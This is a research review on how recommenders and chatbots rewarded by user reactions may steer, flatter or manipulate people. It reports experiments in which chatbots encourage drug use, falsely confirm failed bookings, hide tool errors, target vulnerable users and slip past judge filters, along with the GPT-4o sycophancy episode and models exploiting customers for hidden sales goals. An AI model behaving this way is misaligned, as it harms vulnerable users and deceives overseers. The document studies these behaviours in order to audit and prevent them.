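In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested a longer change by altering the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of desktop users for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives, such as promoting constructive posts or adding credible news. Across the five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The researchers compare this with an average rise of 0.6 degrees a year in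 the United States over the past four decades. They found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found little sign that YouTube's recommendations radicalise people, despite their reputation for it. They built a copy of the site and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, each video led to four recommendations, which either split evenly between the two sides of an issue or favoured the side of the video just watched by three to one. Slanted recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but hardly moved their attitudes to gun control or the minimum wage. The choice of starting video did affect moderates'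 attitudes, so the survey could detect persuasion. Participants watched for only 15 to 30 minutes, though, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

#### Switching a feed on and off

Most of this evidence concerns opinions about parties and policies. A recommender's reward depends more directly on people's tastes in content, and Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) have the best evidence on those tastes, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they paid 4,965 X users in the United States to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made people's opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, but did not affect party loyalty or polarisation. None of these opinions changed among people who switched from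 the ranked feed to the chronological one.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some users started to follow them. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to ranking than for those who had not.

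If this is right, it undermines the most common reading of the Facebook and Instagram results. Researchers who switch off a ranked feed after years of use can find no effect because the feed has already affected its users. The raw figures fit this explanation. Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 20% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who switched from it to the ranked feed. Among people who had used the ranked feed before the experiment, the figure was 22% or 23%, whichever feed they got during it.

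But nobody in the study had ranking switched on and then off again, so the persistence is inferred from comparing a group that had chosen the chronological feed with one that had mostly kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but acknowledge that unrecorded differences, such as a desire for control, might explain part of the contrast.

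### Whether changed people are worth more

The payoff claim needs evidence that connects a change in people to a change in reward. Several of the experiments measured both:

| Experiment | Effect on attitudes | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched on | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | up 0.14 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched off | none detected | down 0.06 standard deviations, not significant |
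| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | no significant change |
| Stray and colleagues, five alternative rankings | party gap 1.5 degrees narrower | per day, 22 seconds less on Facebook, 12 less on Reddit, 19 more on X |

When Gauthier and colleagues switched ranking on, opinions and engagement shifted together, as the payoff claim predicts. But posts in the ranked feed were also far more popular, averaging 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Those posts could account for all the extra engagement, even if the shift in opinion brought X no benefit.

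The other rows have the same difficulty. Stray and colleagues made people slightly less polarised, and their time on X went up. They conclude that we can't assume platforms have found the best available trade-off between business and social good. The result also counts against the idea that polarised users are always more profitable, but it doesn't show that less polarised users are worth more to X, because their feeds differed too.

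Real people's tastes may also be harder to change than those in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. In the Facebook experiment, Nyhan and colleagues found that users who saw fewer like-minded posts for three months engaged with the ones they did see at a higher rate. If people became more interested in whatever they saw, these users should have become less interested in like-minded posts. The result isn't decisive, because the posts that still reached them may have been the most appealing ones.

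A platform can also raise its reward without narrowing anyone's interests. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a Kuaishou recommender designed to recover interests that ordinary training suppresses. The recommender showed people more varied videos, and the number of daily users rose by 0.069%. *ConAlign* calls retention "notoriously difficult to improve", so the gain is valuable by the company's standards.

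A direct test would have two stages. Researchers would give random groups different feeds for some months, then give everyone the same feed and compare how much each group engaged with it. Any difference between the groups would come from how the earlier feeds had changed people. None of these experiments included the second stage.

### What small effects leave open

Sceptics have a good case against the popular claim that social media algorithms polarise people. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarises the Meta studies and suggests that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization". The effects on attitudes that researchers do find are only a couple of degrees out of 100 or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

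The experiments may understate the effects because they are short compared with the years people spend on these platforms. Kuaishou's average user spends more time there each day than Liu and colleagues' participants spent in the whole study. But length alone doesn't seem to make the effects grow. Stray and colleagues found a change of 1.5 degrees over six months, while Piccardi and colleagues found a change of 2.1 degrees in one week. The comparison is rough, since the teams altered feeds differently, and one measured the gap between the parties while the other measured warmth towards opponents. Stray and colleagues also couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most use takes place.

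Another reply is that an experiment on a few thousand people leaves everyone else's behaviour unchanged. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, people who make videos or write posts would adapt to it, and everyone's feed would change again. Such effects could be large. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that a later version of Kuaishou's recommender raised likes, follows, comments and shares by 9.6% to 29.2%, but views of videos new to the system fell by 44.7% in the main app. Newcomers who lose that many viewers may give up or imitate what already succeeds. These results don't show whether that would make the platform more or less polarising.

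Small effects are also weaker evidence against the learning claim than they appear, because a platform can detect much smaller ones than a survey can. With 20 million people in each group, or 5% of Kuaishou's daily users, a test can detect a difference of about 0.001 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects more than a hundred times larger. So a change in users that is far too small for a survey to detect could still influence which version of a recommender the platform keeps, provided it affects how much they engage. A feed could also have a large effect on people without any system having learned to seek it.

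### An audit of the learning claim

The field experiments altered a feed and measured people, whereas testing the learning claim requires altering what a system can learn and measuring its recommendations. Reading the code isn't enough, because the formula contains only weights and predictions. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a similar point about the smaller question of how much the formula's boost for paying subscribers increases their reach. The answer depends on a feedback loop between users and the algorithm, so only the platform could know it, and only if it had run the test.

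Researchers could test whether a recommender exploits user tampering, as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, by comparing the deployed policy with one trained as if recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. Nobody has published such a comparison for a large platform.

The auditor first fits a model of users to the platform's records, which preferably include some periods of random recommendations. The auditor then trains two new policies on simulated users from this model. For the "responsive" policy, users' interests shift with what they see, as the records suggest, while for the "unresponsive" policy, their interests follow the same course whatever it shows them. Everything else is the same, including the reward, the horizon and the way users lose trust after clickbait. Both policies are trained on the same model because an error in the model could otherwise look like a difference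 in incentive.

Two runs of identical training rarely produce identical policies, so the auditor repeats each several times and counts only differences larger than the usual variation between runs. All the policies, including the deployed one, then receive the same stored user histories. Suppose a reader has a 30% chance of clicking on one article and a 10% chance of clicking on another:

| Deployed | Responsive | Unresponsive | Likely explanation |
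|---|---|---|---|
| shows the 10% article | shows the 10% article | shows the 30% article | gives up clicks now in order to change the reader |
| shows the 10% article | shows the 10% article | shows the 10% article | some other reason, such as variety |
| shows the 30% article | shows the 30% article | shows the 30% article | no sign of steering, even if the article changes the reader |

A single case is weak evidence, so the auditor would look for the top row's pattern across millions of histories and check that it disappears for readers whose interests the model predicts are hard to change.

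A live experiment could then test the other two claims. The platform would randomly assign some users to the deployed policy and others to the unresponsive one for several months, then show both groups the same feed. Differences in what they click on would be evidence of influence, and differences in how much they click would be evidence of a payoff. Long tests of this kind are practical. *KuaFu* (2026) reports that a shopping platform kept 5% of its users on an older system for ten months after moving everyone else to a new one. The new system raised sales by 1.37% overall, and the platform gave up those extra sales for the users it kept on the old system.

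Comparing policies in this way would miss steering that comes from how the platform chooses between versions rather than from training. To detect it, the auditor would check whether the versions the platform kept after past live tests had shifted users' interests more than the versions it dropped. A company that stores only the headline results of its tests would lack the data for this comparison, so it would have to start recording users' interests before an audit.

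Outsiders can't do most of this. Piccardi and colleagues developed their browser extension because platforms otherwise hold "the sole power to study the effects of feed-ranking algorithms", but an extension can only rearrange what a platform sends, not retrain the recommender. The 2020 election studies are a precedent for cooperation. Meta's researchers helped run them, but the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan and Meta had no right to block publication. An audit would need similar terms and access to the training system. Because platforms can change their recommenders at any time, a finding that a recommender doesn't steer what people want would apply only to the version tested.

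## What dialogue systems learn when users' reactions are the reward

Chatbots are easier to study than large platforms' recommenders, which outsiders cannot retrain. Researchers can take a freely available language model, reward it for users' approval and read what it writes afterwards. A chatbot also has more ways to win approval. It can flatter, lie, leave something out or word each reply for one person, while a recommender only chooses among things that other people have made. The main weakness of these experiments is that other language models usually play the users.

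### Training on simulated ratings

Much of the later work builds on experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all the tests. In each round it replied to 160 opening messages, while another model played the users and rated the conversations from 1 to 10. The ten best conversations counted as thumbs-up and the ten worst as thumbs-down. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), then made the chatbot more likely to reply as it had in the ten best and less likely to reply as it had in the ten worst. The updated chatbot began the next round with new messages.

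Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The ratings below are averages from the simulated users, before and after training in that setting:

| Setting | What the simulated users liked | What the chatbot learned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | support for a harmful habit | to encourage drug use, gambling, theft or violence | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking help | hearing that a booking had worked | to claim success after the booking tool failed, or to put users off booking | 2.9 | 8.3 |
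| Advice on actions | having tried something risky | to play down the risks so that users went ahead | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics | agreement | to agree strongly with any view, however extreme | 6.8 | 9.6 |

In the therapy setting, a chef who had given up heroin after an overdose asked whether to take some before a critic's visit, and the trained chatbot told him it was a great idea. In the booking setting, the chatbot cheerfully confirmed a table for a couple's anniversary dinner, although no table had been reserved. The user couldn't see the booking tool's error message, so the false confirmation received a good rating.

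In the therapy and politics settings, the conversation ends after one reply, so the chatbot can't gain later reward by changing the user. It earns its rating by appealing to wishes the user already had. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and keep the word "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in people. A one-step horizon doesn't prevent feedback gaming. Scoring replies by the user's original preferences wouldn't reliably prevent it either, since the chef was looking for permission before the chatbot wrote anything.

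The setting about advice on actions comes closer to an influence incentive. A simulated user asks whether to do something risky, such as skipping a dose of medication after an organ transplant, and decides after the chatbot's first reply. Users who go ahead report a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot thus gains later reward by changing the user's decision, much as the simulated news recommender gained later clicks by making its users more partisan.

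Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps. They did not find significantly more harm than with one or two steps, but training was unstable, so this is weak evidence that long horizons are safe.

### Singling out exploitable users

Many people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction would give a low rating to a reply that encouraged the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Each user's first message came with a short profile of that user. Exploitable users rewarded encouragement and had traits such as trusting the chatbot too much. The other users rewarded sound advice and had traits such as independence.

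When only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave well with the rest. In one comparison, two versions of a restaurant owner named Mateo sent the same message about losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The Mateo who was open to feedback got questions about the causes of his anger, while the trusting Mateo got a reply saying that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more often.

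The ratings show why training favoured this split. The last column below combines the two measured averages in the proportions 2% and 98%:

| Chatbot | Exploitable users | Other users | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Trained only on exploitable users | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Trained on the mixed population | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

A chatbot that encouraged everyone's bad habits would do terribly in the mixed population, so it had to tell users apart. Training raised the population's average rating by about 0.39 points, and only about 0.04 of that came from the exploitable users. That small gain was enough to change how the chatbot treated them, but a company watching average satisfaction would hardly notice losing it.

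The chatbot could learn to target exploitable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up experiments, Williams and colleagues made half the users exploitable and varied the clue that distinguished them. When exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use the gullible traits. It could also target users without any profile. When the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, it relied on the user's second message. It then behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others. Deleting stored profiles would thus make targeting less accurate without ending it, and the chatbot would wrongly target some users who had never rewarded harmful replies.

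Williams and colleagues also had a chatbot write notes before replying. In its notes on a trusting user tempted to take methamphetamine to stay awake at work, the chatbot planned to avoid the drawbacks and validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". When the same user was given more independent traits, it planned to help him avoid a relapse. These notes may not show the chatbot's intentions. The researchers had pressed the model to keep explaining its motives, and they warn that such notes may not reflect what produced the reply. In most of the notes, the chatbot justified harmful advice as good for the user.

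### Safety data, filters and tests

To reduce the harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round of training, up to 75% of the data, but the behaviour fell only a little.

The researchers also tried using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tested several versions of this filter, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case.

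In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user wanted a pass to a film festival but worried that the subtitles might be distracting. When the ticket tool failed, the chatbot replied that reading subtitles through several films can be tiring and suggested trying a short film or a trailer first. The reply sounds considerate but never mentions the failure. The judge had access to the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still missed much of this behaviour.

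The judge did better in the therapy and politics settings, where it removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. For instance, it agreed with a truck driver that smoking might be a necessary tool for his job. Filtering changed which conversations the chatbot learned from, but users' approval still determined which of those counted as the best.

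Standard safety tests also missed much of the damage. In one test, a model completes the same sentence 25 times and fails if any completion is toxic. The original model failed on 12% of sentences. The chatbot that had learned to target 2% of users failed on 10%, and it scored almost the same as the original on two tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A therapy chatbot trained with safety data mixed in failed the toxicity test on only 4% of sentences, but it still encouraged harmful habits. None of these tests includes a user like the trusting Mateo, so they give the chatbot no cue to misbehave. An auditor would need conversations like those used in training to catch the problem, and usually only the company has them.

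### Newer and larger models

Llama-3-8B is a weak model by 2026 standards. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those also date from 2024. Stronger models might resist this kind of training if they better understand what would harm a user, but they might also be better at finding the users who reward harm.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, found both effects. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three settings adapted from the earlier experiments. Half the users were exploitable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated exploitable users than other users, and correlated this gap with model size. Larger models exploited users less in therapy conversations (a correlation of −0.84), but more when giving advice on actions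 (0.81) and in politics (0.72).

To explain the reversal, they changed the advice setting step by step to resemble therapy talk. They called the chatbot a therapist, then stated the user's vulnerability outright, then removed the differences in writing style between the two groups of users. After all three changes, larger size was again protective. Larger models seem to respond well to an explicit warning that a person is vulnerable. But they are also better at noticing when a user's phrasing suggests they want validation, and outside an experiment, phrasing is often the only clue that the user is vulnerable.

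The protection in therapy conversations came from safety training, not from size alone. Two medium-sized models without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chatbots. But the researchers couldn't predict which models would avoid exploiting users. Three models from the same family showed no difference at the start, yet one later exploited users more than the smallest models in its family.

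The training method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues had each model write five replies to the same message and learn from the differences in their ratings, so training could only reinforce what the model already tended to write. The earlier method picked extremes from a pool of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply was more likely to enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to the most capable models.

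In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what such models do under instruction. They gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant and a sales goal hidden from the customer. In one scenario, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited her tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

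Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's goal, and 12 used a customer's distress or money troubles to do so. Three Gemini models, including Gemini-3.6-Flash, followed an openly stated goal in roughly nine replies out of ten. GPT-6.1-sol followed the goal in at most about 2% of replies, however the instruction was worded. So a recent model can refuse to exploit people, though many don't. But none of these models had learned the behaviour from ratings, and the result doesn't show whether GPT-6.1-sol would keep refusing after many rounds of training on them. In the smaller models, good behaviour at the start of training poorly predicted how they behaved later.

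### Competing for an audience

A chatbot can also learn to mislead people without singling anyone out. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 members of the public, who explained their thoughts and chose between the messages. The model learned to write more like the winning message and, in the version shown here, to predict what the audience had thought.

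The table gives each trained model's share of wins against its untrained self, where 50% would mean no improvement, and the share of messages in which another model found a problem:

| Task | Model | Wins | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
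| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also produced more populist rhetoric in the election messages and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Both had instructions to stay truthful.

The most quoted figure from this work is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is the Qwen model's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. That increase is serious, but most posts still contained no disinformation. The other model's disinformation fell while its posts became more popular, so winning an audience doesn't always require more falsehood. More falsehood also doesn't always help, since Qwen misrepresented products about 40% more often in sales and gained almost nothing.

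The set-up helps explain the general rise. The simulated customers see only the pitches and not the product's actual description, so the seller isn't penalized for a false claim as long as it sounds plausible. The booking chatbot benefited from the same kind of ignorance. A real shop would get returns and complaints, and a reward that included them would give the seller less reason to lie.

El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred it at nearly the same rate. Training against a simulated audience can therefore produce messages that appeal to real people. It is unclear from this comparison whether people preferred the trained version because of its misleading claims.

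### Training on real users' reactions

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, unintentionally made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

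According to OpenAI, adding users' ratings to the reward combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The others included better use of a user's stored memories, which OpenAI had seen make sycophancy worse in some cases. Because several things changed at once, it isn't possible to tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI says they "likely" amplified it.

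Some expert testers warned that the model felt slightly off, but it scored well on standard tests, and users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. The company's required pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. It released the model on the strength of users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had influenced the result twice, first as part of the reward and then as a reason to release the model. Using approval to decide on a release is a selection step like the one that made Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted learners act for the longer term.

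OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that users later regret, just as a longer horizon discouraged clickbait, but it could also reward a chatbot for making people depend on it, if dependent people report being satisfied. The company's other changes seem safer. It added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests and committed to blocking a release over a model's behaviour even when users' ratings are good.

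In a study from Meta, Han and colleagues rewarded three chatbots partly on a prediction of whether users would react with a heart, giving that prediction a different weight for each chatbot. They tested each one on at least a million messages from users. People had sent hearts to about one reply in a thousand. A moderate weight raised that rate by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness scores by 4%, while a high weight raised it by 28% and lowered the scores by 16%. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

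The chatbot with the high weight also learned to say goodbye more often. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The share of replies with the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot kept saying goodbye to a person who hadn't left. This looks harmless, but the chatbot was exploiting a pattern in people's reactions without serving them any better. Other patterns were less harmless. The heart predictor gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely reward a refusal, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The researchers relied on separate rewards for safety and helpfulness to counteract this. They report no evidence that the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently, but average scores like theirs probably wouldn't reveal it.

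In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on ratings that participants had given to other chatbots' replies two years earlier. They then had 530 of those participants, from 52 countries, talk to these models and an ordinary one without knowing which was which. People preferred the models trained on ratings, which were also wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Models trained on each person's own ratings were only slightly more popular than those trained on everyone's together, so most of the shift came from tastes that people share.

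Chatbots' flattery can be extreme. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses real users' conversations in which chatbots reinforced their delusions. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user, for example by suggesting that an idea could be worth billions. These users are not typical, and the logs don't establish whether training on ratings caused the flattery, since a model can also learn flattery from the text it imitates.

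*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) mathematically models a user who reasons correctly from what the chatbot writes. A user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic falls into a false belief much less often than one who doesn't, but still sometimes does. The informed user soon notices extreme flattery and discounts it, so milder flattery is harder to guard against. Training on ratings might well settle near that milder level, because people presumably stop rewarding flattery once they notice it.

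### Whether the users were built to be exploited

Williams and colleagues built their users' weaknesses into the simulation. In therapy talk, the exploitable users always rewarded encouragement and nothing else. The booking tool failed every time, and risky actions always turned out to be enjoyable. The researchers concede that parts of this are unrealistic, but say they aimed to show what could happen, not how often it does. Like the simulated news feed, the experiments test whether a learner finds an opportunity that the researchers put there.

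Williams and colleagues' main defence is the result with 2% of users. If a chatbot can learn to target so small a group, the average user doesn't have to be exploitable for the problem to arise. Some real users would very likely give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that supported a bad habit. Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm, as of 2024, came from companies among the few publicly known to train on users' engagement or feedback. These cases suggest that the training may contribute to the harm, but there are too few of them to separate its effect from that of the kind of people those companies attract.

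Real feedback is much sparser and less consistent than simulated feedback. At Meta, only 1 reply in 1,000 received a heart. But companies can collect a lot of feedback. The data for Meta's heart predictor included about 100,000 replies with hearts. If 2% of these hearts came from people who reward harmful encouragement, the predictor would have had about 2,000 examples, with up to ten turns of conversation each, from which to learn what those people have in common. It is not known whether that is enough to produce targeting.

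Simulated users can't settle the question of targeting, because targeting depends on how individuals differ, and simulations are least reliable about that. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants in the same experiment. The simulation ranked the models in roughly the right order overall, but it predicted a given person's preferences far less well than that person's own earlier choices did. The simulated users also talked about different things than the real participants and resembled one another much more than real people do. General findings, such as the popularity of agreeable replies, may therefore carry over from simulations to real users, but a simulation could easily make targeting look easier or harder than it is.

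Evidence from real users supports the claim that rewarding approval makes chatbots more sycophantic. The claim that it also makes them pick out vulnerable people and harm them is based on simulations. An experiment on real users would be expensive, and in a setting like therapy it would expose people to that harm. A company could learn a lot, and more safely, from its existing records. It could compare a chatbot's replies before and after training on ratings, group them by how each user had rated earlier replies, and look for harmful changes that appear only among users who had rewarded harmful replies.

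### What only users can tell a model

Users notice mistakes that models miss, so a system that refused to learn from them at all would lose useful information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to hard questions, such as removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked a model to improve each answer, with or without a simulated user's complaint. A strong model, Gemini-3-Flash, fixed 86.3% of the errors on its own and 95.6% when given a full explanation. In a smaller test, telling it only that the answer was wrong raised its success rate to 89.7%.

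With complaints from real conversations, the same model's success rate rose from 70% to 89%. This result is less certain, because another model classified each problem as fixed or not, and on these conversations its labels often differed from a human checker's.

The study also casts doubt on using models to judge replies in place of users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the planted errors that Gemini-3-Flash had fixed only when given the complaint, and showed a stronger model the revisions made with and without it. The stronger model preferred the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. Models tend to overlook the same errors when judging as when writing. Williams and colleagues' filters, which were meant to catch replies that users liked but shouldn't have, also failed often, so neither users nor model judges can safely replace the other.

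These results concern written complaints that a model uses to correct one answer. They don't show that a thumbs-up is a good reward, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training. A complaint like "this command deletes everyone" identifies a fault that others can check, whereas a thumbs-up shows only that someone was pleased, either because the answer was right or because it was flattering. Users can also lie, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) demonstrates that a small amount of malicious feedback can teach a model false information that it then repeats to everyone.

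A company could therefore learn most from users about things they can check, such as whether a program ran or an answer addressed their question. It could ask about a restaurant booking after the planned dinner, when users would complain about a false confirmation. Waiting would help less with conversations about therapy or politics, because the chatbot may by then have changed the user's standards. In those conversations, a company could still use complaints to find faults but leave approval out of the reward.

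## Telling manipulation from legitimate influence, and measuring it

A designer who wants to penalise manipulation, or filter it out of training data, must first recognise it. The model that filtered the booking chatbot's conversations had a list of deceptive behaviours to look for, but it still passed manipulative replies that read as considerate advice. Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation even between people, so there is no agreed definition for a program to apply.

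### Four dimensions

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues sort the existing definitions by four things that a definition might require.

| Dimension | Question | Possible measurement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Would influencing the person raise the system's reward in training? | a causal influence diagram of the training set-up | deciding which variables to draw |
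| Intent | Does the system behave as if it were planning the influence? | change what its actions achieve and see whether it adapts | the system's predictions and aims are hard to read |
| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | ask them, or test whether they can predict what it will do | people guess wrongly, and asking can prompt a "yes" |
| Harm | Is the person worse off than if the system had not acted? | compare them with an estimate of how they would otherwise have fared | choosing the comparison is a value judgement |

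Intent is the hardest to establish. Carroll and colleagues cite Hal Ashton's definition, under which a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The booking chatbot had alternatives to claiming success, and it benefited from good ratings in training. But to show that it foresaw the user's false belief, researchers would have to find that prediction inside the network, and they have no reliable way to do so.

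The four dimensions can give different answers about the same behaviour:

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covert | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recommender tries posts at random, and one frightens a reader into a bad purchase | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A chatbot openly makes a user feel guilty until she cancels a trip she would have enjoyed | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A tutoring program quietly picks exercises that build a pupil's confidence | yes | yes | yes | no |

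The recommender in the top row is based on a case that Carroll and colleagues use to argue for including intent in the definition of manipulation. It accidentally did something covert and harmful that its reward favoured, and it may never do it again. A definition without intent would still call this manipulation.

They lean towards requiring manipulation to be covert. On their account, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The guilty traveller, like Klenk's Janice, fits neither description well. She resents the pressure, but she could still have gone on the trip, and coercion usually means leaving someone only one acceptable option. Klenk's definition, which doesn't require covertness, handles such cases better.

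The term "incentive" is also ambiguous. A chatbot that imitates manipulative text lowers its training error, which counts as an incentive if any improvement in the training score does. But nobody's reaction affects that error, so a causal influence diagram has no path to reward through a person and therefore shows no incentive to influence one.

Carroll and colleagues don't choose a final combination of dimensions, and they recommend taking precautions without waiting for one. Different people may reasonably need different dimensions. For example, an engineer choosing a reward needs to know about incentives, and a court awarding damages needs to know about harm.

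### When a change in someone's tastes is legitimate

A ban on all deliberate influence would rule out the tutoring program, since its purpose is to change what pupils know. The program will probably change their tastes too. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that preferences and behaviour affect each other. People do what they like, but they also come to like what they do and what they find easy. A program that only made a pupil better at algebra would therefore tend to make her like it more.

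Suppose a program earns reward for each exercise a pupil named Ruth completes in a school year. Ruth starts the year disliking mathematics, and she will do more exercises if she learns to enjoy them, so the program has an influence incentive. One version gives her puzzles just within her reach until she enjoys working things out. Another gives her a daily streak that she loses if she misses a day, praises everything she does, and hints that her friends in the art club are wasting their time. By summer, Ruth does mathematics for pleasure under either version.

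One test could compare Ruth with the person she would have become without the program. Some training methods use this natural drift as a baseline. Left alone, Ruth would still dislike mathematics, so both versions of the program fail the test, as would most good teaching. The result also depends on what "without the program" means. For recommenders, Carroll and colleagues list random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's product and no platform at all as possible baselines. If Ruth would otherwise have had an inspiring human teacher, both versions pass. Natural drift can also be harmful. If her classmates were about to mock her out of the art club, a program that did the same would match her natural drift and pass the test.

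A second test is to explain to Ruth in the summer how the program worked, then ask whether she is glad of the change. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users whether they approve of a change after it has happened, and explaining the method first makes the test stricter. Ruth may feel used when she hears about the hints, and go back to her friends. But she may forgive whatever led her to mathematics because she now loves it, much as Pettigrew's reluctant parent would be glad of the child. The explanation may also tell her too little to help. Engineers often know only that training kept whatever made pupils continue, which is equally true of the puzzles and the streaks.

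Franklin and colleagues describe two kinds of preference that a designer could ask about beforehand. A meta-preference is about which preferences to have. Ruth might wish she liked mathematics because she wants to be an engineer. A preference-change preference is about how preferences form. Ruth might be happy to come to like mathematics through puzzles but object to flattery. On this test, a change is legitimate if Ruth wanted the new preference and accepts how she got it.

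| Test | Puzzles | Streaks, flattery and hints |
|---|---|---|
| Matches how Ruth would have changed with no teacher | fails | fails |
| Ruth endorses the change after hearing how it happened | passes | may well pass |
| Fits what Ruth wanted beforehand | passes if she wanted to like mathematics | fails if she objects to flattery |

Only the last test reliably separates the two versions, but it is hard to apply if Ruth is young. At nine, she may have no view on how her tastes should form. She may even prefer to go on disliking mathematics because her friends laugh at people who enjoy it, and most adults would teach her anyway. The program could also first persuade her that streaks are harmless fun and then use them with her approval. Counting only the answers she gave at the start would prevent this, but it would bring back the lock-in that makes initial reward unattractive.

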